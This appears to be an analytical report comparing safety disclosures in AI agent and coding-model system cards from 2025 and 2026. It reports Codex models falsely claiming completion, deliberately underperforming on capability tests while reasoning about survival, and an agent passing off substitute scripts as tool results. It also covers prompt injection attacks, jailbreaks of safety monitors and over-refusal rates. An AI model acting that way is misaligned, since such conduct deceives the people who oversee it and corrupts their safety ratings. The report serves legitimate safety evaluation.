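OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) sorts an agent's risks by who causes the harm. A user may ask for something harmful, such as ordering ingredients for an illegal drug. The model may make a mistake on a harmless task. Or a website may contain a prompt injection that instructs the agent to harm its user, for instance by sending a password to a stranger.

Agents also threaten privacy because they can type their user's details into the wrong form or gather scattered facts about someone else into a profile that no single website contains. Web access may also make a model more capable by letting it look up what it doesn't know.

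A parent model's system card is little help in assessing most of the risks of a browsing or computer-use agent. GPT-4o, as a chat model, did not make purchases, so OpenAI had no rate of mistaken purchases to apply to an agent based on it.

### Operator

OpenAI published the Operator system card on 23 January 2025, when it released the agent to a limited group of users as a research preview. Earlier that month, The Decoder had relayed a report that worries about prompt injection had delayed the launch. The Decoder also noted that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba had criticised Anthropic for releasing its own agent without proper safeguards.

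Operator looks at screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard. OpenAI trained it from GPT-4o, first on examples of computer use and then with reinforcement learning, which taught it to reason and correct its errors. The Preparedness Framework at the time had four risk categories, each rated from Low to Critical. Operator inherited GPT-4o's ratings in two of them, Medium for persuasion and Low for cybersecurity. These claims are *reasoned*. OpenAI argued that using a computer could plausibly affect only two of its tests, one on biology and one on autonomy. That argument works for the mouse and keyboard but is weaker for the reinforcement learning, because reasoning and error correction are also useful for hacking.

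OpenAI adapted the other two tests and ran them on Operator. In the biology test, Operator had to use online design tools and suppliers, and it succeeded 1% of the time. In one task it reached the upload page of a DNA supplier in all ten attempts. In another it always found the right Ebola genome but never copied out the first 60 letters correctly. The autonomy test measured whether the agent could acquire resources for itself. Operator rented a powerful server in 60% of attempts but failed most of the programming tasks, often because it misread passwords and other long strings from the screen.

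OpenAI rated both categories Low, which was fair for Operator. But the ratings depended heavily on Operator's poor visual perception, a weakness that a better model or a text-based tool could remove. More detailed prompts alone raised the success rate on one programming subtask from 0% to 90%.

OpenAI tested a version of Operator without safeguards on 100 typical tasks to see how often it made everyday mistakes. It made 13 errors, five of them hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder for the wrong date. OpenAI then trained Operator to ask for confirmation before actions with outside effects. On 607 test tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have, and OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Confirmations prevent a mistake only if the user reads the request and spots the error,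 so they don't help people who click "yes" out of habit.

Operator refused 97% of harmful agent tasks, but it also wrongly refused 45% of the harmless requests in a standard set of chat prompts, compared with 10% for GPT-4o.

The prompt injection test used 31 scenarios in which attacks had worked on earlier versions of the model. The attacks succeeded in 62% of the scenarios without protection and in 23% after training. OpenAI also added a separate monitor that watches the screen and pauses the agent when it detects a suspected injection. The monitor caught 76 of 77 attempted injections and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. After testers found new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. The quick repair is reassuring, but the 99% applies to attacks OpenAI already knew about.

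The outside testers included the company Scale AI and individuals in twenty countries. OpenAI told them to avoid causing real harm, so they often worked with mock websites and emails. OpenAI acknowledged that their findings might not capture the worst case.

### Deep research and its late card

Deep research spends several minutes searching the web and then writes a report with citations. OpenAI launched it on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to Pro, its most expensive consumer plan. Pro users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area got access on 5 February, and subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan on 25 February, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). OpenAI also published the system card on 25 February, 23 days after the first Pro subscribers got access.

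Critics immediately noticed that deep research had no system card. The review *We're in Deep Research* complained that OpenAI also hadn't discussed red teaming (testing by people who act as attackers) or publicly explained the omissions. It pointed out that OpenAI had published a card for o3-mini, a smaller model, two days earlier, apparently without using deep research in the tests. In the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI releases deep research agent*, a commenter asked why OpenAI had published no Preparedness evaluations for the agent "even though it uses o3". An online petition, *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card*, objected that OpenAI had promised a card only for the wider release to Plus users, and asked whether OpenAI assumed that Pro users posed no risk.

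Deep research ran on an early version of o3, but OpenAI did not publish a system card for o3 itself until April. Until then, readers had no system card for the underlying model.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) says that the company carried out "rigorous safety testing, Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews" before the Pro launch, and did more human and automated testing of selected risks before widening access. Both statements may well be true, but the tables of results have no test dates, so readers can't tell what OpenAI knew at the launch on 2 February and what it learned while customers were already using the agent.

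The card disclosed for the first time that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had rated deep research Medium in all four categories. No earlier OpenAI model had reached Medium in cybersecurity. In biology, OpenAI wrote that several tests showed its models "on the cusp" of helping novices create known threats, which would have meant a High rating. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release a model rated Medium after safeguards, but not one rated High. The launch therefore complied with the rules, but the public did not learn how close the model was to the limit until the card was published 23 days later.

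The card was thorough once it appeared. OpenAI tested the agent itself in every risk category and did not carry over ratings from another model. It also tested a version without the final safety training, because refusals can hide ability. On long questions about making biological weapons, that version scored above 20% in each category of question, while the released model reliably refused and scored 0% on the physical steps.

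External red teamers tried to get around the safeguards, and one used deep research to find the social media channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. Specialists from Signature Science, a national security company, tested whether the model could help design new biological threats. They found it clearly better than OpenAI's o1, but none of their 31 scenarios reached High.

OpenAI tested the agent's privacy protections with 200 generated requests for personal data and 55 written by hand. The released agent handled 98% of the generated requests and 96% of the handwritten ones correctly, compared with 78% and 69% for a version without the protections.

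Ten tests measured the agent's resistance to prompt injection, five with text and five that included images. After OpenAI's additional training, no attack succeeded in eight of the tests, and one succeeded in each of the other two. The image tests were small, with 32 to 39 cases, and even 39 cases without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%. OpenAI also stopped the agent from constructing its own web addresses, so that even a successful attack could not send out a password inside one.

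### When looking things up counts as ability

A browser makes capability tests harder to interpret. If the answers are online, the model can look them up instead of solving the problems, and its score will overstate its skill. In 12 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge, deep research solved 70% of them with web access and 47% without it.

OpenAI then reviewed the agent's attempts and saw that in many of them it had found published hints or complete solutions. Excluding those attempts lowered its single-attempt success rate on professional challenges from 29.6% to 17.7%, which was within the margin of error of the rate without browsing, so web access had added little or no hacking skill.

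The gain in biology looks more real. Browsing added four percentage points on an unpublished test of practical know-how, and the model could not have found the test's answers online. An attacker can also look things up, so a developer that removes every search result from a test measures the model's reasoning but not the help a person could get from it. Both measurements are useful, but a parent model's score without a browser is poor evidence of that help.

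### The o3 Operator addendum

On 23 May 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model behind Operator with one based on o3. The API version remained based on GPT-4o. OpenAI (2025) documented the change in a five-page addendum to the o3 and o4-mini system card, repeating the Operator tests that were easy to rerun and relying on earlier results for most of the others.

The new model did slightly better on most of the repeated tests. It asked for confirmation 94% of the time, up from 92%, including in every financial transaction in the test. It refused all the harmful agent tasks and wrongly refused fewer harmless requests. Its susceptibility to prompt injection fell from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one scenario if the test still had 31.

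The addendum's comparison on StrongREJECT, a public test of jailbreaks, appears to contain an error. It lists scores of 0.97 for the new model and 0.37 for the old Operator, but in the January card, 0.37 was the score of plain GPT-4o and Operator scored 0.66. The January scores also came from a stricter measure, which counted only the most effective jailbreaks, so the comparison doesn't show whether the new model improved.

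o3 Operator responded safely to 92% of requests for semi-restricted personal data, compared with 100% for o3, the model it is based on. OpenAI did not comment on the difference, although unsafe responses matter more in an agent that can find the data itself.

The addendum states that o3 Operator "inherits" o3's ratings below High in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. For biology, OpenAI says it confirmed that the agent did worse than o3 on its tests but gives no scores, so the claim is *reported*. The claims about cybersecurity and AI self-improvement are *reasoned*, because OpenAI argues that the agent had little extra training and no direct access to a terminal or coding environment.

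The argument about training is reasonable, since much of the new data taught the model when to refuse or ask for confirmation. The argument about tools is less convincing, because a browser can open a coding environment on the web. In OpenAI's January test, Operator succeeded in two of ten attempts to run a protein-prediction program in an online notebook. The addendum mentions no outside testers.

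### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI combined Operator and deep research into ChatGPT agent, a new model in the o3 family that could do long research tasks, operate a browser, run code in a terminal and read a user's connected files. OpenAI published a full system card for it, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), and treated the model as High capability in biology. Eight weeks earlier, the company had given o3 Operator an inherited rating below High.

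OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent reached the threshold. It explained that its earlier models were already close, and that recent gains might each look minor but could together carry a model across. Considering these gains together is the right approach when each new model is compared with an already more capable predecessor.

Outside tests gave some support to the decision. SecureBio found the agent roughly as good as o3 on most biology tasks but better on those that required many sources. On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any other model, so the true gap is probably smaller. SecureBio also saw the agent write substitute scripts when a design tool would not run and present their output as the tool's results, as it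 had seen o3 do.

OpenAI tested cybersecurity and AI self-improvement again instead of inheriting o3's ratings. It had made its set of hacking challenges considerably harder since the o3 card, so it ran o3 on the new set as well and found little difference. It also put its three computer-using models through the same agent tests:

| Test (% correct) | Operator, GPT-4o | Operator, o3 | ChatGPT agent |
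|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring stray instructions on screen | 82 | 89 | 95 |
| Not leaking data from the conversation | 75 | 80 | 78 |
| Not fetching private data and leaking it | 58 | 75 | 67 |
| Asking for confirmation | 90.8 | 92.1 | 91.0 |
| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks | 92 | 98 | 89 |

ChatGPT agent was better than o3 Operator at ignoring stray instructions but worse on the other four tests, though the difference in confirmations is small and OpenAI says the agent's figure is an underestimate. Its weaker resistance to data theft is more worrying because it could reach more of a user's data than o3 Operator could. These scores cover only the model. OpenAI also added monitors, limited the terminal's network access and switched off ChatGPT's memory so that attackers could not steal data from it. OpenAI said it might later revisit the terminal and memory restrictions, so the launch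 card is weak evidence about any later version with memory or wider terminal access.

To protect against biological misuse, OpenAI added a classifier that identifies conversations about biology and a second model that judges whether an answer is dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute, which began its tests on o3 with an earlier set of safeguards, found seven universal attacks, which work across many different questions. OpenAI reproduced all seven in early versions of ChatGPT agent and patched them. The research group FAR.AI found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours and warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring.

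OpenAI also ran an experiment with people who had scientific training but no background in biology. They took an hour-long quiz on making anthrax or the poison abrin, either with the agent or with only a search engine and similar resources. Those with the agent averaged 50.5% on abrin and those without it averaged 44.7%. The averages on anthrax were almost equal. Each group had 33 to 48 people, which is enough to make a large benefit unlikely but not to rule out a modest one.

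No heading in the card covers deception or exceeding instructions, although OpenAI did test the agent for factual errors. The card therefore has almost nothing on alignment, like the other three documents. Their tests of "model mistakes" measure accidental errors, so an agent that knowingly took a forbidden shortcut could still do well on them.

### Google's and Anthropic's computer-use models

Google released its own browser agent, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, in October 2025. It is Gemini 2.5 Pro with further training in controlling web pages, so it was made in much the same way as OpenAI's Operator. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) is five pages long and includes a table of scores on web and phone tasks. The agent scored 69.0% on one web test, where Operator scored 61.3%. For safety, the model card relies on Google's evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

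The card identifies the right risks (prompt injection, irreversible mistakes and the release of sensitive information) and describes protections such as confirmation before a purchase. Google says that it tested the model with automated evaluations and red teaming, and introduces a list of results "for some of the internal safety evaluations", but no results follow. The launch post, *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model*, refers readers to this card for a description of the risks. The card shows that the agent was better than Operator at navigating websites, but not how often malicious websites misled it.

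Google also said the agent was out of scope for assessment under its Frontier Safety Framework because it can only control browser and phone interfaces. This claim is *reasoned* but weak. Nine months earlier, OpenAI had considered the same limitation and decided it should test whether a browser agent could order DNA and rent servers. The results for Operator were reassuring, but OpenAI needed the tests to establish that.

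Google later built computer use into its general models. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* reports that Google described special training against prompt injection but published no research or red-team results to support it. According to Google's developer guide *Computer use*, Gemini 3 and 4 models can also scan screenshots for hidden instructions if developers switch this on. Two products that use the same Gemini model can therefore have different defences.

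Anthropic reported on computer use in the main system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. The success of attacks depended heavily on the test setting, according to figures relayed by SuperAlign, a little-known website. When the model worked as a coding agent with a restricted set of terminal tools, attackers with 200 attempts never succeeded, with or without extra safeguards. When it controlled a graphical screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% with 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

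If these figures are accurate, prompt injection results with one set of tools are almost useless for predicting results with another, even when the model weights are identical. The figures also suggest that reporting a single rate per test, as OpenAI did in its 2025 agent documents, can badly understate the danger from a persistent attacker.

### Agent tests in the 2026 flagship cards

By 2026 OpenAI's main models could operate a computer, and their system cards covered this ability. The always-on dots agents still got their own appendix, but for the basic tools, the agent and the parent are now the same model, so the agent's safety disclosure relies much less on a separate parent card.

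OpenAI first changed how its agents decide when to ask the user for confirmation. It had trained earlier agents to follow a single fixed policy. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) explains that OpenAI now puts the policy in the model's standing instructions and trains the model to obey it. This lets OpenAI correct the policy quickly and lets outside developers adapt it to their products. But a confirmation score applies only to the policy OpenAI tested, so a developer who writes a looser one can't assume the same protection.

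In the same card, OpenAI reported tests of prompt injection through connected services and through function calls (requests the model sends to other software). GPT-5.4 improved on attacks through email and got slightly worse on those through function calls. OpenAI warned that the test cases came from the same data it had used for training, so the scores do not show how well the model would resist a new kind of attack.

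The GPT-5.5 card of April 2026 kept the confirmation test and described injection attacks only through connected services. It also covered the accidental destruction of a user's work, which Operator's card had barely considered. OpenAI tested whether the model could undo its own changes after a long session without touching changes the user had made in the meantime, and found it significantly better at this than GPT-5.4 Thinking. Tests of misbehaviour in coding sessions also helped make the card more informative about unsupervised behaviour than any of the 2025 agent documents.

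Some detail about the product was lost in the move. The sections on confirmations and prompt injection in the GPT-5.5 card each contain only a short explanation and a table. Neither lists the kinds of mistakes the agent made on everyday tasks, as the Operator card did, or gives a false-alarm rate for a prompt injection monitor. Readers can compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4, but it is harder for them to tell what mistakes the model makes on tasks such as shopping.

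For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added tests in realistic browsing and office settings. It found Astra significantly more resistant to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to take destructive actions. Tenten, a third-party site for developers, reports that in one computer-use test, unintended behaviour fell from 22.0% for Sol to 2.4% for Astra without a safeguard called Auto-Review, and from 4.3% to 1.8% with it. The safeguard removes most of the difference between the two models, so the first pair of figures is the relevant one for anyone who builds an agent without it.

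## Coding models and the Codex series

OpenAI also merged its coding models into its general ones, but only after releasing five with their own safety documents. Between May 2025 and February 2026, it released codex-1, GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex for its coding agent, Codex. Their safety documents show which tests OpenAI kept, added and dropped as the models improved. The table marks a test as absent for a model if OpenAI published it for at least one of the other four but not for that model.

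| Model | Form | Parent | Tests repeated | Tests absent | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| codex-1, May 2025 | Addendum | o3 | Harmful content, jailbreaks | Images, destructive actions, scores for dangerous capabilities, outside alignment tests | o3 |
| GPT-5-Codex, September 2025 | Addendum | GPT-5 | Harmful content, jailbreaks, malware, prompt injection | The same four, plus false claims of completion | GPT-5 Thinking and o3; codex-1 on coding tests |
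| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Full card | An unnamed update of OpenAI's reasoning model | Harmful content, jailbreaks, images, malware, prompt injection, dangerous capabilities | False claims of completion | GPT-5.1 Thinking; earlier Codex models on coding tests |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | Addendum | GPT-5.2 | Harmful content, jailbreaks, hacking requests, destructive actions, dangerous capabilities | Images, prompt injection, false claims of completion, outside alignment tests | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max; GPT-5.2 Thinking on hacking requests |
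| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Full card | None named; combines strengths of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex | Harmful content, hacking requests, destructive actions, dangerous capabilities, outside alignment tests | General jailbreaks, images, prompt injection, false claims of completion | GPT-5.2 Thinking; earlier Codex models on coding tests |

The choice of baseline sometimes makes it hard to see what a variant inherited from its parent model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) compares the chat safety scores of GPT-5.2-Codex with those of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the previous coding model. This comparison helps a customer who is upgrading, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.2-Codex still refuses the requests that GPT-5.2 refuses.

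OpenAI compared GPT-5.2-Codex with its parent, GPT-5.2 Thinking, on cybersecurity requests and found that the variant followed its policy less often. On cases from real use, the parent complied 96.6% of the time and the variant 92.1%. On synthetic cases, the rates were 99.3% and 93.9%. OpenAI described the variant as "slightly below" its parent.

### Chat tests and the argument from intended use

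OpenAI ran its standard refusal tests on codex-1 because the model "can operate conversationally", even though OpenAI didn't expect people to use it as a general chatbot. It tested GPT-5-Codex the same way. Four of that model's eleven content scores were lower than those of GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI attributed to "natural noise" without giving margins of error. OpenAI also wrote that GPT-5-Codex beat o3 on every baseline safety test, but in its own figures, o3 scored higher on the test for sexual content involving minors (0.957, compared with 0.945 for GPT-5-Codex).

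In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), published in November, OpenAI began to question whether such conversational tests reflect real-world risk for a coding model, and promised not to deploy this one in any general-purpose chat application. OpenAI had little need for this argument at the time, because the model matched or beat GPT-5.1 Thinking on 12 of 13 content tests. The exception was mental health, where the failure rate rose from 31.6% to 48.1%.

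A month later, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.933 on StrongREJECT, the jailbreak test, down from 0.967 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the failure rate doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%. OpenAI called the lower score acceptable for the same reason as before, that it did not expect anyone to use the model for conversation. Scores also fell on eight of the 12 content tests, and failures on erotic content rose from 2.8% to 9.2%. The mental health score rose from 0.597 to 0.896.

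The coding training may have made GPT-5.2-Codex less resistant to jailbreaks than its parent. The GPT-5.2 card reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than GPT-5.1 Thinking on a filtered version of StrongREJECT, so the general models improved while the coding models got worse. However, the general and coding models may have been tested on different questions, and OpenAI published no direct comparison between GPT-5.2-Codex and its parent.

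The premises of OpenAI's argument are that the tests measure harms that arise in conversation and that people will not have those conversations with a coding model. The first holds for emotional reliance, which is hardly a concern when an agent is repairing a database. It is weaker for jailbreaks, because an attacker can also use a jailbreak to get malware from a coding agent.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI replaced StrongREJECT with jailbreak tests aimed at hacking, which suit a coding model better. OpenAI reports that red teamers spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor that screens for dangerous cyber requests and found six universal jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. OpenAI's red teamers used GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex instead of the new model, but OpenAI thought the results were unlikely to differ significantly for the new model, because the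 test targeted the monitor. This claim is *reasoned*, and fairly convincing because the monitor is a separate model.

Whether the premise about use holds depends on who builds the product. OpenAI promised only that it would not itself put the model in a chat application. thezvi's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was at first available only inside Codex. Four days after release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the model was rolling out in Cursor, GitHub and VS Code. These are tools for programmers, so the rollout fit the intended use.

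API access, which lets developers build their own products on a model, is harder to reconcile with the argument. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI planned for API customers that serve many end users, and offered them a way to label each user's requests so that OpenAI could act against individuals who misuse the model. Such a customer could build a chatbot, and OpenAI describes no technical restriction that would prevent it. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.2-Codex through an OpenAI API, so that model could also run outside Codex, though ordinary customers may not have had the same access.

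OpenAI could have tested the premise by measuring how often Codex users raise sensitive subjects. It used a similar method for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, when it took anonymised conversations with the previous model, had GPT-5.4 rewrite the last answer, and estimated how often the new answers would break its rules. For harassment, it estimated that 99.9534% of answers would comply. A similar estimate from Codex sessions would have shown whether the lower chat scores mattered in practice. Without one, the argument from intended use is *reasoned*. It justifies giving emotional reliance scores little weight inside Codex, but not overlooking a doubled jailbreak failure rate in a model that other companies may build on.

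### Network access and prompt injection

The codex-1 model worked in a cloud container that used the internet to download the user's code and any necessary software. The container lost its connection before the model took control, so the model could not send the user's code to an attacker even if a prompt injection succeeded.

OpenAI later relaxed this limit because users wanted to decide how much internet access to allow. By the time of GPT-5-Codex, users could allow access for each project, either to chosen sites or to the whole web. Codex could also run on a user's computer, inside a sandbox that by default blocked network access and edits outside the project folder. If a command failed in the sandbox, the user could approve running it with full access.

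The sandbox is part of the Codex product, so a new model can use the same one as its predecessor, and OpenAI described it in nearly the same words from September to February. But a limit that was fixed for codex-1 had become a default setting, so it protects only users who leave it on.

OpenAI tested codex-1 against prompt injection by placing malicious instructions in coding tasks. Some tried to make the agent abandon its task, and others told it to end with the answer "HACKED!". On this test, codex-1 and GPT-5-Codex each resisted 98% of the attacks, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max resisted all of them. With scores this high, the test had little room to show improvement. OpenAI's examples are also milder than the attacks it warns about, such as stealing a codebase or planting a backdoor.

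OpenAI published no prompt injection results for the next two models, although users could now give them access to the open web. In the introduction to the GPT-5.2-Codex addendum, OpenAI promises details of safety training against prompt injection, but no section on it follows. The addendum therefore gives no evidence for its claim that this training protects the model. It would have been more useful for OpenAI to run a harder test than to stop reporting results.

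### Destructive actions and the user's own edits

In its May 2025 addendum for codex-1, OpenAI also noted that an agent running on a user's own computer might accidentally destroy data, a risk that codex-1's container largely prevented. GPT-5-Codex ran on users' computers, but its addendum includes no test for this risk.

OpenAI introduced a test for destructive actions with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt them when the user edited files while the agent was working. For instance, an agent might find an unfamiliar change and restore the old version, deleting the user's work. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. It then measured how well the model preserved a user's changes and avoided destructive actions.

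The GPT-5.4 card adds a harder test, in which the agent must undo its own changes after a long session without touching the user's. The scores from the two tests are:

| Model | Avoids destructive actions (%) | Preserves user's work in long sessions (%) | Undoes its own changes perfectly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 66 | Not published | Not published |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70 | Not published | Not published |
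| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 75 | Not published | Not published |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76 | 18 | 9 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 88 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 86 | 53 | 18 |

On the original test, the failure rate fell from 34% to 12% between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. This is a safety gain on a problem that the parent model's chat-based tests would never have revealed. The training may not account for all of it, because with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also added instructions to the command-line version of Codex telling the model to ask the user about conflicting edits. OpenAI doesn't say whether the test included these instructions.

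However, GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than its predecessor on the harder test. OpenAI had trained the Codex models on situations much like those in the original test, so the score on that test may overstate how well they protect a user's work after hours of editing. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI also trained on the harder task, preserved the user's work far more often but still failed almost half the time.

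### Deception and sabotage

codex-1 had one genuine alignment test. When early versions received an impossible task, such as changing code that did not exist, they often claimed to have completed it. OpenAI trained the model in deliberately faulty environments, for example with key files missing, and penalised it for reporting results that did not match its actions. After this training codex-1 admitted defeat far more often. OpenAI expected to keep improving on this, but published no score on the test for any of the later Codex models. The GPT-5-Codex addendum is *silent* on deception and sabotage.

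Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about as deceptive as GPT-5 overall, but found that in some tasks the coding model more often falsely claimed to have finished or deliberately underperformed. Apollo thought this might indicate a greater tendency towards reward hacking, a risk when coding training uses weak graders. These findings are the best sign in the series that a coding model's honesty needs to be tested separately, but they are *reported*, because OpenAI published no rates.

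The GPT-5.2-Codex addendum again omits deception and sabotage, but the card for its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, supplied some of the missing evidence seven weeks later. It reports sabotage scores from Apollo, which are averages of the best of ten attempts on a scale up to 1. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.66, below its parent GPT-5.2 at 0.75, while GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88. Apollo had told the models to sabotage another model, for instance by planting a backdoor, so the scores measure capability and do not show that a model would do this unprompted.

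The evidence on how GPT-5.3-Codex tends to behave is only *reported*. Apollo found low rates of covert deception, comparable to those of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI also said that monitoring its staff's use of Codex suggested a low propensity for misalignment, but this monitoring was done after the fact and was at issue in the SB 53 dispute.

Apollo also found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. This makes the capability results less reliable, because the model may be more capable in biology than its scores suggest. OpenAI already treated the model as High in biology, which limits the practical effect, but the same behavior in a model rated below High would be a reason to doubt the rating.

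### Why two models got full cards

Capability explains better than product type why OpenAI wrote full cards for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex but addenda for the other three models, since all five served the same product. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was OpenAI's first model trained to use compaction, which lets an agent keep working on a task after it reaches the limit on how much text it can consider at once. It passed all four of the simulated network attacks that OpenAI had also run on GPT-5, which had failed them all. GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, passed 12 of 15 such attacks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex.

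GPT-5.2-Codex was a smaller advance. OpenAI called it the most cyber-capable model it had deployed, but it passed eight of the 11 attacks in OpenAI's December set, one fewer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI still tested it thoroughly on biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so its addendum contains about as much capability testing as a full system card.

Another possible explanation is the lack of a detailed parent card. GPT-5.1 had only a four-page addendum, and OpenAI never released a GPT-5.3 Thinking. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card reported some of the cybersecurity results missing from the GPT-5.1 addendum, including that GPT-5.1 passed only one of the four attacks.

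The November card also shows why developers shouldn't assume that a parent model's cyber findings apply to its coding variant. In September OpenAI wrote that the extra training data for GPT-5-Codex emphasised a human-like coding style, but it also mentioned significant improvement on hacking tests, without giving scores. The November card shows that GPT-5-Codex passed two of the four attacks that GPT-5 had failed. OpenAI avoided the mistake by testing the variant, but it didn't publish the figures until two months later. The September addendum doesn't mention AI self-improvement, although coding skill matters more to that category than to any other.

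Outside testers saw a smaller advance in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max than OpenAI did. Irregular found that it solved nine of 17 medium hacking challenges and none of six hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and one hard one. Irregular had not made full use of compaction, which probably explains part of the difference. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people two hours and 42 minutes, up from two hours and 15 minutes for GPT-5. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range of one hour and 15 minutes to five hours and 50 minutes.

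### Coding in the general models

On 5 March 2026, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI based these safeguards on those for GPT-5.3-Codex. It also moved the destructive-action test from the coding models' cards into this one, using the coding models as baselines.

After the merger, the argument from intended use no longer applies, because a general model serves ChatGPT users as well as programmers. Programmers also get more information about alignment. OpenAI estimated rates of several deceptive behaviours in ordinary use and tested whether a monitor could detect misbehaviour by reading GPT-5.4's reasoning. The monitor performed worse overall than it had with GPT-5 Thinking, but it was nearly perfect in tests where an agent might act against its user's interests.

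The GPT-5.4 card omits some information about Codex that programmers previously had. It has no section on the Codex sandbox or its network settings, and its prompt injection tests cover connected services and function calls, not the coding tasks in the earlier Codex test. A team deciding whether to let Codex browse the web therefore has to look elsewhere for Codex's default protections.

OpenAI kept this approach for its later flagships. The GPT-5.5 card included the tests on recorded coding sessions, and none of the eight entries on OpenAI's update list on 24 November 2026 was for a separate coding model. A general card still doesn't tell programmers everything they need to know about their model. For example, the August 2026 safety document on GPT-5.6 Sol described a version that Codex did not run.

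## Cybersecurity models that refuse less

Security teams often need the same help from an AI model as criminals do. A tester hired to break into a company's systems has to produce working attacks, and a general model will usually refuse to help. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders run into high refusal rates across frontier models. Developers have responded with permissive variants, which have deliberately weaker safeguards and are open only to vetted users. Developers want these variants to drop some of the parent model's refusals, so the question for inheritance is whether anything else changes as well.

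### Removing filters and retraining the model

A developer can make a model more permissive by switching off the classifiers around it, which leaves the weights unchanged, or by training the model further to refuse less. OpenAI uses both methods in Daybreak, its access programme for security professionals. Daybreak Blue gives approved customers GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber filters. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained from Sol.

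In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company measured how often each version responds to requests for advanced offensive work:

| Model and access | Weights | Requests completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | Sol | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Sol | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Retrained | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Retrained | 95.0 |

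Removing the filters from Sol added half a percentage point, and retraining it added another 93. Retraining had a much larger effect because OpenAI chose requests that Sol itself tends to refuse. The filters matter more for ordinary defensive work, some of which they block by mistake.

Findings about Sol's capabilities and alignment should carry over well to Daybreak Blue, because the weights are the same. OpenAI also runs many of its safety tests without the production filters, so those results may describe Blue better than they describe the standard product.

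The findings are less certain for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and one looks particularly doubtful. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI defended broad access partly by arguing that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, but it then trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at exploiting them.

### OpenAI's Cyber models from April to November 2026

The series began in April with GPT-5.4-Cyber. According to AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity*, OpenAI made the model less likely to refuse legitimate security work and added the ability to analyse compiled programs. The parent model's system card dates from 5 March, before the variant's release. It is unclear whether OpenAI published a separate card for GPT-5.4-Cyber.

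GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that the preview was "not intended to significantly increase cyber capability" beyond GPT-5.5, because the company had trained it mainly to be more permissive. This *reasoned* claim is plausible, but it describes the purpose of the training and not its result. The post mentions no system card and is *silent* on whether the more permissive model was more likely to exceed its instructions.

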